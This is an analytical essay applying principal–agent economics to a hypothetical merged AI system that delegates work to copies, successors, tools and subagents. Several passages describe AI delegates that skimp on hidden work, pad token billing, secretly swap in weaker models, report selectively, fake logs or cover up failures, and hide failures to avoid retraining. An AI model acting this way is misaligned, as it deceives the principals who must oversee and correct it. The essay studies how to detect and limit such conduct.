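# Principal–agent slack between a merged AI system and its subagents

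## Merging, delegation and agency costs

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, whose aims differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Economists developed the idea mainly for companies, where owners depend on managers. Writers on advanced AI have applied it to a case that does not yet exist, in which several AI agents merge into one system that pursues a goal they agreed on. The merged system might delegate work to subprocesses, copies of itself, a more capable successor it builds or simple tools, and some of these delegates might act on aims of their own. Slack is the resulting loss to the merged system.

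Some writers expect a merged system to have far lower agency costs than a company. This idea comes from a comparison between two ways of cooperating.

### Trade or merge

Two companies that want to work together can contract with each other or merge. If they contract, they pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. A merger removes part of that cost, but the joint company then has to get its managers and staff to serve it. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard definition of this second kind of cost. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to that agent. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (assurances that it will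 not harm the principal, or will make good the harm), and the residual loss, which is the welfare the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from what the principal would have wanted. If a shop's owner pays $5,000 for audits, the manager pays $1,000 for a bond against theft, and the manager still spends $4,000 of profit on an unnecessary office, the agency cost is $10,000.

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice between trading and merging that companies do, but on better terms. To merge, the two would create a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.) Trade would cost the AIs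 what it costs companies, but merging would cost them less. Owners have to keep watching managers, whose private interests never go away, whereas the two AIs need only satisfy themselves, while they build the third, that it will try to optimize the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than establishing what source code an existing AI is running.

He concluded from this, conditionally, that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a single one. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could instead rewrite themselves to share one utility function, provided that a trusted third party checks the rewriting. This process may stop when only two remain, because the last pair has no third party to check the rewriting.

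### The weighted sum

Suppose the first AI cares mostly about telescopes, the second cares mostly about forests, and the merged system can use a valley for one or the other.

| Use of the valley | First AI's utility | Second AI's utility | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Forest | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

With equal weights, the merged system builds telescopes. If the first AI's weight is below 0.4, the merged system plants the forest instead. The founders bargain over the weights before the merger. Afterwards, the merged system assigns each outcome a single number and picks the outcome with the larger one.

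A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. If the parties share beliefs about what every policy would lead to, then a Pareto-optimal policy (one that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off) maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that the result fails when beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighting of the two utilities cannot carry out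 that policy. The Pareto-optimal robot must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what it sees.

Dai had run into the same problem within two months of his first message. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. An attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units to each AI in its best other use, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, and the guesses differ. Separately, each AI expects 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it goes ahead. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance and expects only 1.35 units, so it tries neither. The two AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. AIs with the same beliefs can also refuse. Suppose one AI gains 1 unit if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gains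 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI with equal weights will pursue whichever goal is slightly likelier to succeed, so the AI with the worse odds, which wanted a nearly even chance, will refuse to merge. Dai inferred that rational AIs might agree to merge only into a system that standard decision theory would count as irrational.

Delegation is still a problem, and the corrected form of the goal may make it slightly worse. If the weights change with what the merged system observes, a subagent that has missed some of those observations is working toward an outdated version of the goal, even if it is completely loyal.

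### A firm of copies

Eleven years later, Dai (2019) made a related argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that does not need explicit utility functions. Companies gain economies of scale as they grow, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and a company stops growing when this cost cancels the gains. Dai argued that almost all the coordination costs that stem from differing values would disappear if every worker were an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human work) that tried to do what the chief executive wants, as copies of a single suitably built AGI would. He included among these costs principal–agent problems, monitoring and auditing, costly signalling, and trades that fail because one side knows more than the other. Such a firm could grow far larger than any today, and Dai saw no reason, on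 efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

Economists have since taken up a similar idea. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)* bases the theory of organizations on governance costs that come from human incentives and information. It predicts profound changes in the structure of industry, but this prediction too depends heavily on whether AI agents can resolve incentive problems more efficiently than people do.

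Commenting on Dai's post, Rohin Shah accepted that principal–agent costs would disappear but doubted that this settled the matter. He argued that different copies know different things and that sharing knowledge takes resources. At the large companies where he had worked, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand easily, not that his goals differed from the company's. Dai replied that economists mean something else by asymmetric information. A buyer conceals what she would pay because the seller would use the figure against her, whereas two copies with the same values can just ask each other and get an honest answer. He thought the technical overhead of moving information was a much smaller problem. Where a plan is too complex to convey, he added, the firm can run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive who looks for the rare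 gains from coordinating them. He took this arrangement from the economist Robin Hanson.

Shah became more convinced that principal–agent issues outweigh the other factors. Dai kept some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and had never told him what the other factors were. Both relied only on economic theory and experience of office life, and Dai mentioned the old enthusiasm for Soviet central planning as a warning to people who predict from theory.

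Shah also asked about comprehensive AI services, a future described by Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, in which many systems, each optimized for one task, together do what others expect from a single general AI. Shah thought that principal–agent problems were likely between such services. Dai agreed, and took this as another reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI. But this also limits Dai's own argument, because the savings come from workers who share the same values, and a firm that trains each worker separately for its task cannot assume it will get those savings.

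### What a single check covers

The check that Dai described in 2008 establishes whether the new AI will try to optimize the agreed function. The founders perform it once, on the merged system, and it does not cover anything that system later creates or employs. The merged system is then a principal itself and must either verify its subagents' aims and conduct or trust them, so the agency costs that its founders avoided may recur between it and them.

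Jensen and Meckling observed that agency costs arise at every level of a firm, because a manager needs the cooperation of divisional vice presidents but cannot control them perfectly or without cost, so they divert some resources to their own ends. For AI, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a special type of principal–agent problem. An agent too limited for its goals can make tools, make successors, or learn and grow, but this is worthwhile only if the result is more capable than what it had. The first agent decides exactly what its successor looks like, which no employer can do. Yet the successor is more intelligent, it is useful only if it has some freedom to act on things its maker does not know, and its maker may be unable to specify fully what it wants. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping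 your own goals the same over time. If they are right, a merged system faces this problem as soon as it starts to learn, even before it creates any subagents.

Dai could fairly reply that the founders can leave delegation to a merged system that really does maximize the agreed function, because it will want faithful delegates for the same reason they wanted a faithful system, and will spend effort on getting them. This addresses worries about the system's motives, but not whether it can make delegates that share its goal or recognize the ones that do not. As a reader of Dai's 2019 post pointed out, Nick Bostrom had anticipated much of its argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom claims only that the modules of an AI "need not have individual preferences that diverge" from those of the whole, so a merged system would still have to bring that about.

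### Slack and transmission error

When a merged system orders a design for a bridge, it is the principal, and the subprocess that draws up the design is the agent. Two gaps in the principal's knowledge cause problems in this kind of relationship. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economists' names for them to systems in which one AI supervises others. In moral hazard, or hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does after it takes the job, as when an employee shirks because nobody can observe effort. In adverse selection, or hidden information, the principal cannot see beforehand what kind of agent it is choosing, as when a buyer cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one. Adverse selection would be a problem for a merged system that hired outsiders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns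 of economies in which AI agents act as delegates of other agents whose objectives nobody knows.

Commercial AI agents already provide an example of moral hazard. Many of them bill by the token, a short chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. *Contracting for LLM Delegation (2026)* points out that such an agent gains by padding its answers, overthinking simple problems, or secretly using a cheaper, weaker model. That agent has its own costs and revenue, so the example concerns trade between separate parties. Delegates inside a merged system don't bill for their work, so hidden action does harm only if a delegate has some other aim to serve.

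Slack therefore differs from transmission error. In the valley example with equal weights, telescopes score 6 and a forest scores 5. A delegate that cares only about forests plants one, and the merged system loses 1 through slack. Another delegate fully shares the merged system's goal but receives a garbled order and also plants a forest. The loss is again 1, this time from a transmission error. The two cases look identical from outside. A loss counts as a transmission error if the delegate would have avoided it given the full instruction, the right information and enough ability.

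Real cases can be hard to classify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* separates a specification gap, where the principal cannot write its objective down completely, from an information gap, where the agent relies on sources that the principal never sees and would have rejected. The information gap produces transmission errors, while the specification gap can produce either a transmission error or a difference in goals. For example, an agent with orders to "resolve tickets quickly" closes customers' tickets without solving anything. Clearer instructions will help if the agent misunderstood what its principal wanted, but not if it understood and cared only about the number of tickets closed. Rauba and colleagues use the term agency loss for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it got, and measuring that gap alone cannot show which of the two happened.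 They hold, as Dai did against Shah, that private information by itself is harmless as long as agents report truthfully and want the same thing.

Agency cost is broader than slack because it includes the resources spent on preventing slack. A merged system that checked every step of every delegate might have no slack but still have high agency costs. The same trade-off appears in the permissions that people give AI agents today. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, wider rights to act reduce how much the principal has to review but raise the residual loss, because more can go wrong.

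### Four kinds of delegate

A merged system could delegate work to a copy, a successor, a tool or a subprocess, which is a part it starts for a particular job. A subagent is any delegate that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an assigned task, so a subprocess, copy or successor can be one. *AOrchestra (2026)* describes a present-day system of subprocesses built from language models. Its orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task and combines the results, creates subagents as needed and specifies each one's instructions, context, tools and model.

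A copy starts with the same program as the original and, Dai assumes, the same values. A successor is a new or modified system, usually more capable, that takes over some or all of the merged system's work. Demski and Garrabrant worry most about this kind of delegate because its maker may be unable to follow its reasoning. A tool, such as a calculator, returns an output when called and pursues no goal between calls.

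The word "tool" can mislead. In *AOrchestra*, the orchestrator sends requests to its subagents through tool calls, as it might to a calculator. But unlike a calculator, a subagent chooses a series of steps before it answers, and the orchestrator can be wrong about why the subagent chose them.

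## Whether a merged system has to delegate

A merged system would have no slack if none of its parts ever chose anything. Large computations already run this way. When a thousand chips train a language model, each chip multiplies the numbers it receives and passes on the result. It cannot favour one outcome over another. The loss from a faulty chip is a transmission error, not slack. A part can cause slack only if it has an aim of its own and the discretion to settle some question the merged system has left open.

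According to *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026), the information behind a collective decision in human societies almost always starts out scattered across the population, but the computation can happen in one place, in many places, or in a hierarchy whose lower levels have some autonomy. So scattered information alone does not force a merged system to delegate, because the system can collect reports, decide centrally and send back orders.

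Orders can also contain conditions. "If the pump overheats, shut it off" leaves the part nothing to decide, and in principle the merged system could write an order for every situation a part might meet, but the number of situations grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and fifty in more than 10<sup>15</sup>. A short rule often covers most of them, but some will need an answer that nobody worked out in advance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect this to remain true among machines, partly because the machines themselves add new contingencies. When such a situation comes up, the part has to ask the centre or decide for itself.

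### Signal delay

Asking takes time, because no signal travels faster than light (about 300,000 km per second, or 200,000 in optical fibre). The table assumes a data centre with 500 metres of fibre between the two parts that are furthest apart.

| Where the part is | Distance | One way | Question and answer | Steps of a 3 GHz processor meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | 0.5 km | 2.5 microseconds | 5 microseconds | 15,000 |
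| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 8 billion |
| Mars | 55 to 401 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 1 to 8 trillion |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 800 quadrillion |

The Mars times match those NASA gives for commands to reach its Perseverance rover. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes as the round trip, but that is roughly the one-way time.) The last column matters because a faster mind gets through more thinking while it waits, so the same distance is a bigger handicap.

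Delay forces a local decision only if something changes before the answer arrives. A leaking fuel tank would keep losing fuel during a 44-minute wait for instructions, whereas rocks on Mars stay where they are. According to JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, the signal delay stops engineers from steering with a joystick, so specialists on Earth plan a route and the rover's navigation program steers around hazards itself. The planned waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. With this program, Perseverance crossed a boulder field in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). The other rovers would still have got across, so local choice only saved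 time here.

The rover's program has very little discretion, because engineers wrote the rules it uses to judge rocks. A delegate at Proxima Centauri would need much more. It would also learn of any change in the weights on the founders' goals at least 4.2 years late.

### Bandwidth, memory and parallel work

A merged system can decide centrally only if it can get the facts to the centre. In 2024 NASA tested a laser link with its Psyche spacecraft that reached 25 megabits per second from 140 million miles away. From 249 million miles, about as far as Mars ever gets from Earth, the link peaked at 8.3, and NASA reports a sustained rate of 6.25 near that distance. A single high-definition camera produces about 1,500 megabits per second before compression, about 240 times the sustained rate. The experiment returned 13.6 terabits in total, according to JPL's *Deep Space Optical Communications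 (DSOC)*, or about two and a half hours of that camera's uncompressed video.

Compression helps a great deal, but it requires choosing what to leave out. A fixed program can drop detail that no viewer would notice, but deciding which of ten thousand rocks are worth reporting to the merged system takes judgment. A part that makes this decision has discretion even if the centre makes every other decision, and a part with its own aims could report only what suits it.

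Communication between stars would be extremely slow. The two 2024 rates fall off roughly with the square of the distance. If that pattern held as far as Proxima Centauri, and ignoring noise, Psyche's equipment would send back about one bit every twenty minutes. A system a million times faster would send about 800 bits per second.

Even when facts reach the centre, the centre has to make use of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a company, such as a chain of cafés, whose headquarters can attend to only K of its N cafés. Let λ be the factor by which a local manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the cafés together, and α the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

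λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α at 0.5, a headquarters needs λ above about 1.5 if it can attend to all of them, and above 15 if it can attend to only ten.

The α term in this formula does not apply to a merged system. It comes from bargaining, since a manager who owns her café works harder when she could walk away with it. A loyal subprocess needs no such motive, so the condition becomes λ > N/K. The formula also overstates the centre's losses, because it assumes that a café that headquarters owns but cannot attend to loses most of its return, whereas a real headquarters would leave it a rule book. But the centre's attention is still limited. By their account, models in 2025 could take in between 200,000 and 1 million tokens at once. If a thousand lines of research each sent the centre a 1,000-token report, they would fill the larger capacity before it had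 considered any of the reports.

Parallel work therefore needs discretion only when the branches take different courses depending on what each one finds. A thousand searches for a mathematical proof need it, unless the centre can follow them all and choose every next step, whereas the thousand chips do not. Splitting the work is also not always worthwhile. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which a single strong agent with tools matched or beat groups of agents.

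### Hayek's argument and powerful AI

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case that a centre cannot know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the information needed to find the best use of resources never exists in one place, though if one mind had it all, the problem would be one of pure logic. A panel of experts might hold most scientific knowledge, but nobody can assemble "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He gave the example of a shipper who earns a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, using facts that may be worthless a few days later. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that the statistics that reach a planner lump together goods whose differences in location and quality may determine the right decision. He concluded that the planner has to leave decisions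 to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's "man on the spot" also needs to know about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was prices. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economize, without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need a numerical value for each resource to avoid recalculating everything after each small change. A merged system could similarly send its delegates values instead of orders. That would take very little bandwidth, but it would only help if the delegates want what the values measure.

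Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, raised the possibility that AI has weakened Hayek's argument, even if he was right in his own day. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it largely has. In their model, a café's manager should own it if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. If AI can turn that knowledge into data, it can move to headquarters, and the gains from coordination then favour central control. Their early example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, whose head office in the 1980s used a program to tell stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They allow that signal delay would keep some decisions local even in an economy run entirely by AI, but they expect much more centralization overall.

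Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, disagrees. He argues that data are not the same as knowledge, that much economic knowledge comes into existence only when people act on their own initiative, and that a planner still has to get people to report truthfully. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, applies a similar argument to companies, which in his view can plan internally only because outside markets supply them with prices. Thinking Machines, an AI company whose business is customizable models, adds in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* that central planning fails because of the nature of knowledge, and that more intelligence would not help. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no facts are hidden.

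Much of this opposition concerns people, and is weaker when applied to a merged system. Delegates that share its goal have no reason to misreport. A chef may be unable to write down what she knows, but a language model's skill is stored in parameters that can be transmitted. At Psyche's sustained data rate, sending a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters to Mars would take about a month. Zou's point that acting produces knowledge still holds, since only drilling reveals what is under the ground, but the subagent that drills can report what it finds. For a merged system, Hayek's argument therefore depends mostly on whether reports arrive in time and whether the centre can absorb them. Davidson's point about prices is harder to dismiss. A merged system that owned everything would have no outside market to take prices from, and would have to calculate its own values from the scattered facts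 that Hayek thought nobody could collect.

Simulation has not settled this question. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computational planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market, and the planner did better in every world. But the simulation gave the planner much of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner would lack. The planner used the table showing which industries supply which others, and the simulated firms did not. In one representative world, 41% of sectors had no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show planning to be better.

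### One mind or many parts

Some writers on AI argue that a merged system is not delegating when it hands out work internally. They hold that two AIs able to communicate already amount to one AI with a different utility function, wherever the hardware is. For any strategy the two would choose together, some single AI would choose the same one, so it makes no sense to count how many AIs there are. On this view, even a subagent on Mars is part of the merged system.

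Others expect any realistic mind to remain a collection of parts that can pursue conflicting goals. Suppose the merged system starts a subprocess to secure cooling water for a data centre and then decides to use air cooling. Unless something stops the subprocess, it will keep trying to get water. Those who hold this view generally admit that people and companies usually act as if they had one goal, and that designers might make an AI more unified than any person. Whether the parts would form factions is a separate question.

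If the parts are one agent, losses should shrink towards zero as communication improves, and which part gets a job should matter only because of what that part knows and can do. If the parts have aims of their own, some loss will remain however good communication gets, their reports will leave out inconvenient facts, and retraining a part will change the results even when its knowledge and abilities stay the same.

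In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit looks for a theory that could cover both cases. He calls a system hierarchical when it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, predicting each by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A company and its departments are an example. He wants mathematics that describes both levels with the same kind of object, lets them hold different beliefs, and lets one level have goals about the other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. He does not yet have this mathematics.

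One reader of Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which a choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Two players each toss a coin to choose heads or tails. Each toss can be intended, because a player who expects the opponent to anticipate any definite choice does best to randomize. But the pair's behaviour cannot be intended, because a single mind controlling both coins would never strictly prefer to toss them. The result of tossing is an average of four definite outcomes, and at least one of the four is as good as the average. So a single AI that copies the two players exists, as the one-mind view says, but it is not pursuing any goal.

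The one-mind argument also assumes the cooperation that is in doubt, because it starts from the strategy that the parts "would choose together". The opposite view has a gap too, because components need not be agents, as the chips show, and parts that do make decisions may share one goal. *A Phylogeny of Agents* notes that the same fully automated firm can look like a market or like a single maximizer, and can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. The number of agents in a merged system is therefore a poor guide to its slack. It is more useful to ask which parts have discretion and what they would do with it.

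### When central control is enough

A merged system can make every decision centrally if it runs in one data centre, works on problems whose facts are all available to it, such as proving theorems, and can hold in memory whatever each decision depends on. It can also decide centrally for distant sites if little is lost by waiting for an answer. Suppose a stalled mine loses 1 unit of value a minute. While waiting for an answer from a centre on Earth, it would lose 0.04 units on the Moon, 6 to 44 on Mars, and about 4.5 million at Proxima Centauri. The merged system should delegate a decision if it expects to lose less from the delegate's slack or errors than from the wait. If it expected to lose 5 units per delegated decision, it would make the Moon's decisions itself and delegate those for Mars.

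A merged system has to give a subagent discretion when an event needs a response before the centre can answer, and the right response depends on facts that no rule written in advance covers. It also has to do so when a decision depends on more facts than the communication link can carry or the centre can process. Tools without goals could do some of the work, but something on site would still have to decide when to use them. The system can avoid delegating only by staying away from places where these conditions hold, which means giving up whatever it would have gained there.

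## How hidden action produces slack

A merged system faces the problem of hidden action whenever it gives a subagent discretion and can see only the result of the work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), shows that most of the basic theory's insights appear when the agent chooses between just two actions.

### A worked example

A principal gives a delegate a job. Success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Thorough work succeeds with probability 0.9 but reduces the delegate's payoff by 12, while skimped work succeeds with probability 0.6 and doesn't reduce it. The 12 might represent tiredness for an employee, or computing time that a subagent would rather spend on an aim of its own.

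Thorough work yields 90 on average and costs 12, leaving 78. Skimped work yields 60, so thoroughness adds 18 of surplus. A principal who could see the work would pay 12 for thoroughness and keep 78. A principal who sees only the result can offer a bonus *b* for success. The delegate then expects 0.9*b* − 12 from thorough work and 0.6*b* from skimping, so it works thoroughly only if 0.3*b* is at least 12, which requires a bonus of at least 40.

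If payments cannot fall below zero, that bonus leaves the principal with 0.9 × (100 − 40) = 54. It gets 60 by paying nothing and tolerating skimped work, so it does that, and the 18 of surplus is lost. The principal knows the delegate's costs and odds and correctly predicts the skimping, but preventing it would cost more than it is worth.

In general, the smallest bonus that induces thorough work is the cost of that work divided by how much it raises the chance of success. This bonus does not depend on how much the principal values the result, so bonuses make more sense when the stakes are high. Here the principal would start paying the 40 if success were worth more than 120.

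The table divides the agency cost in the example into Jensen and Meckling's three parts (monitoring, bonding and residual loss). Their "monitoring" includes controlling an agent through budgets, pay policies and operating rules, so the part of a bonus that exceeds the delegate's cost counts as monitoring.

| Arrangement | Work | Principal keeps | Delegate keeps, after its costs | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
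| Principal sees the work for free and pays 12 | Thorough | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus | Skimped | 60 | 0 | 18 (residual loss) |
| Bonus of 40 | Thorough | 54 | 24 | 24 (monitoring, through pay) |
| Principal spends 10 to see the work and pays 12 | Thorough | 68 | 0 | 10 (monitoring) |
| Pay of 16 for success, deposit of 24 lost on failure | Thorough | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The principal always keeps 78 minus the agency cost, so it should choose the arrangement with the lowest agency cost. Perfect monitoring is worth buying only if it costs less than 18.

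The last row is a form of bonding. The delegate puts up 24 of its own, which is what it would otherwise gain from the bonus, and the problem disappears. Holmström lists a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about its average payoff) among the cases where hidden action causes the principal no loss. The principal can rent the job to a delegate that pays a fixed price, keeps whatever the job produces, and so has every reason to work well. But this requires a delegate that can bear losses, and a subprocess that owns nothing can't. Baliga and Sjöström call this constraint limited liability, and their *Decentralization and Collusion* (1998) builds a theory of delegation on it.

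A delegate may also care about the principal's result. If it gives that result a weight *w* relative to its own costs, thorough work is worth 90*w* − 12 to it and skimped work is worth 60*w*, so it works thoroughly without pay if *w* is at least 0.4. A weight of 0.4 gives it the same incentive as the bonus of 40. A delegate with a weight of 0.1 still needs a bonus, but only of 30, which leaves the principal 63 and makes the bonus worth paying.

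### Which signals are worth using

Success is 1.5 times as likely after thorough work as after skimped work, and failure is four times as likely after skimped work as after thorough work. Failure is therefore stronger evidence of how the delegate worked, but a principal that cannot take anything from the delegate can only reward success. Holmström (1979) showed in *Moral hazard and observability* that the best contract adjusts pay according to how strong the evidence is, as if the principal were trying to infer what the agent did, even though it already knows what the contract will lead the agent to do.

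His main result is that an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the result doesn't already give. If a customer's precautions affect whether a burglar breaks in but not how much he takes, an insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss is not evidence of carelessness. A landowner should not hold farm workers responsible for a crop destroyed by a natural disaster.

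A noisy signal can still be useful. Suppose the delegate's work leaves a log that looks right 80% of the time after thorough work and 20% of the time after skimped work, whether or not the job succeeds. The principal pays a bonus only if the job succeeds and the log looks right, which happens with probability 0.72 after thorough work and 0.12 after skimped work. A bonus of 12/(0.72 − 0.12) = 20 is therefore enough to induce thorough work. The principal pays 14.4 on average and keeps 75.6. Although the log is wrong one time in five, it is worth 15.6 to the principal, nearly as much as perfect monitoring. It has this value only if the delegate cannot produce a log that looks right without doing the work.

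Holmström proved this for agents who dislike risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent. This fits the last row of the table, where the principal already keeps 78 without seeing the work. In the example, the log has value only because the delegate cannot pay a deposit.

Principals can also save money by checking only some of the work. Holmström pointed out that if a check reveals the action exactly and the penalty can be unlimited, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough to deter skimping. If the delegate earns 12 per job and loses 1,000 when caught skimping, the principal needs to check about 1.2% of jobs. Without penalties the saving is much smaller, because the delegate risks only its fee. If the principal checks half the jobs, the fee has to rise from 12 to 24. If it checks only failures, as many organizations do, a skimping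 delegate escapes 60% of the time and the fee has to rise to 30. That leaves the principal with 60 minus the cost of the checks, so it would do better to tolerate the skimping.

### Delegates that share what they produce

The merged system may see only the combined output of several delegates. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses this case. Suppose two delegates share their joint output, and each can do a task that adds 10 units to it but takes effort equivalent to 6 units. If one idles, output falls from 20 to 10. To deter idling, the sharing rule has to reduce the idler's share by at least 6. Since nobody can tell which one idled, it has to reduce both shares by at least 6, a total of 12. Output falls by only 10, so no rule that divides all of it between the delegates can deter idling.

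With a cost of 4 instead of 6, some rule could work in this simple case. Border (2004), in notes on *Moral hazard in teams*, proves more generally that if agents can vary their effort by small amounts, no rule that shares out the whole output will get the efficient effort from two or more of them.

The solution is to leave some of the output undistributed. If the principal pays each delegate 7 when output reaches 20 and nothing otherwise, a delegate that idles saves 6 in effort but loses 7 in pay. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, which must be willing to keep the money when the team falls short. However, if each delegate expects the other to idle, both idle. According to *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987), such a contract also does not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk.

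This result depends on the delegates dividing the output between them. Two delegates can instead each value the whole output, and if each gives it a weight of 0.6 or more, both do their tasks, even though the weights add up to more than one. A merged system whose delegates share its goal therefore does not have to find out who did what in order to motivate them, though that information would still help it correct mistakes.

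The 1982 paper also concludes that "competition per se is worthless". Comparing agents helps only by providing information, for instance when two agents face the same bad luck and one does better. A merged system could therefore benefit from comparing two subagents on similar jobs, but making them compete would add nothing more.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to teach what the tests cover. The model supports this objection, because when tasks compete for an agent's attention, a reward for one takes effort away from the others. The harder the others are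 to measure, the weaker the reward should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured perfectly.

The lecture gives two cases in which rewards went wrong. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily, and some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test after a federal law introduced incentives based on test scores.

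The worked example changes in the same way if the delegate can spend 5 to make a failed job look like a success. With a bonus of 40, its best plan is to skimp and cover up the failures, which gives it 40 − 0.4 × 5 = 38, compared with 27.5 if it works thoroughly and covers up its rarer failures. The principal now pays 40 every time for a result worth 60 on average, so it keeps 20, compared with 60 if it offered no bonus. The bonus depends on what the principal sees, so it fails if the delegate can change that. A delegate that works unpaid because it gives the result a weight of 0.4 has no reason to cover anything up, since it cares about the result itself.

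Holmström and Milgrom suggest other ways to handle hard-to-measure work. The principal can remove the rewards for competing tasks, or forbid outside activities, so that the agent gives up less by doing the unmeasured work. It can also divide the work, giving one agent the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and another agent the rest. A firm has to find people to fit such jobs, but a merged system could create a delegate for each. Holmström and Milgrom also point out that when the agent's interests coincide with the principal's, the principal needs no incentive pay.

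### Delegates that need no wage and can be rerun

An employer has to pay employees enough to keep them, but a subprocess cannot leave, so the merged system only has to supply the computing time for thorough work. If the delegate has no aim of its own to spend that time on, any positive weight on the result is enough to motivate thorough work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an AI with this advantage. It compares an AI whose choices are closer to what the principal wants with a human who has to be motivated to learn which choice is best. The principal sometimes spends less on making the AI reliable in order to keep the human trying.

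If the delegate has its own aim, a bonus is a poor remedy inside a merged system. The bonus would have to be something the delegate can use, such as computing time, and the delegate would use it to pursue the aim that caused the problem. The 24 that a human delegate keeps is a transfer to another person, whereas a merged system would be giving it to a goal it does not value, which is itself slack.

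The merged system could use threats instead. If the delegate lost something it valued at 40 whenever a job failed, for example through retraining, it would work thoroughly without pay. But this would also punish the delegate for the one thorough job in ten that fails by bad luck, and give it a strong reason to hide failures.

Reruns change the example more. If the merged system notices a failure immediately and can undo it, it can run the skimping delegate again. Three skimped attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, which is better than one thorough attempt. If each attempt uses few resources, the merged system would have little reason to care about the skimping. But this calculation assumes that attempts fail independently. If the delegate skips the same step every time, a job that fails once will fail three times. Failures must also be visible and reversible, so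 rerunning could help with a bad proof but not with a fuel leak on Mars.

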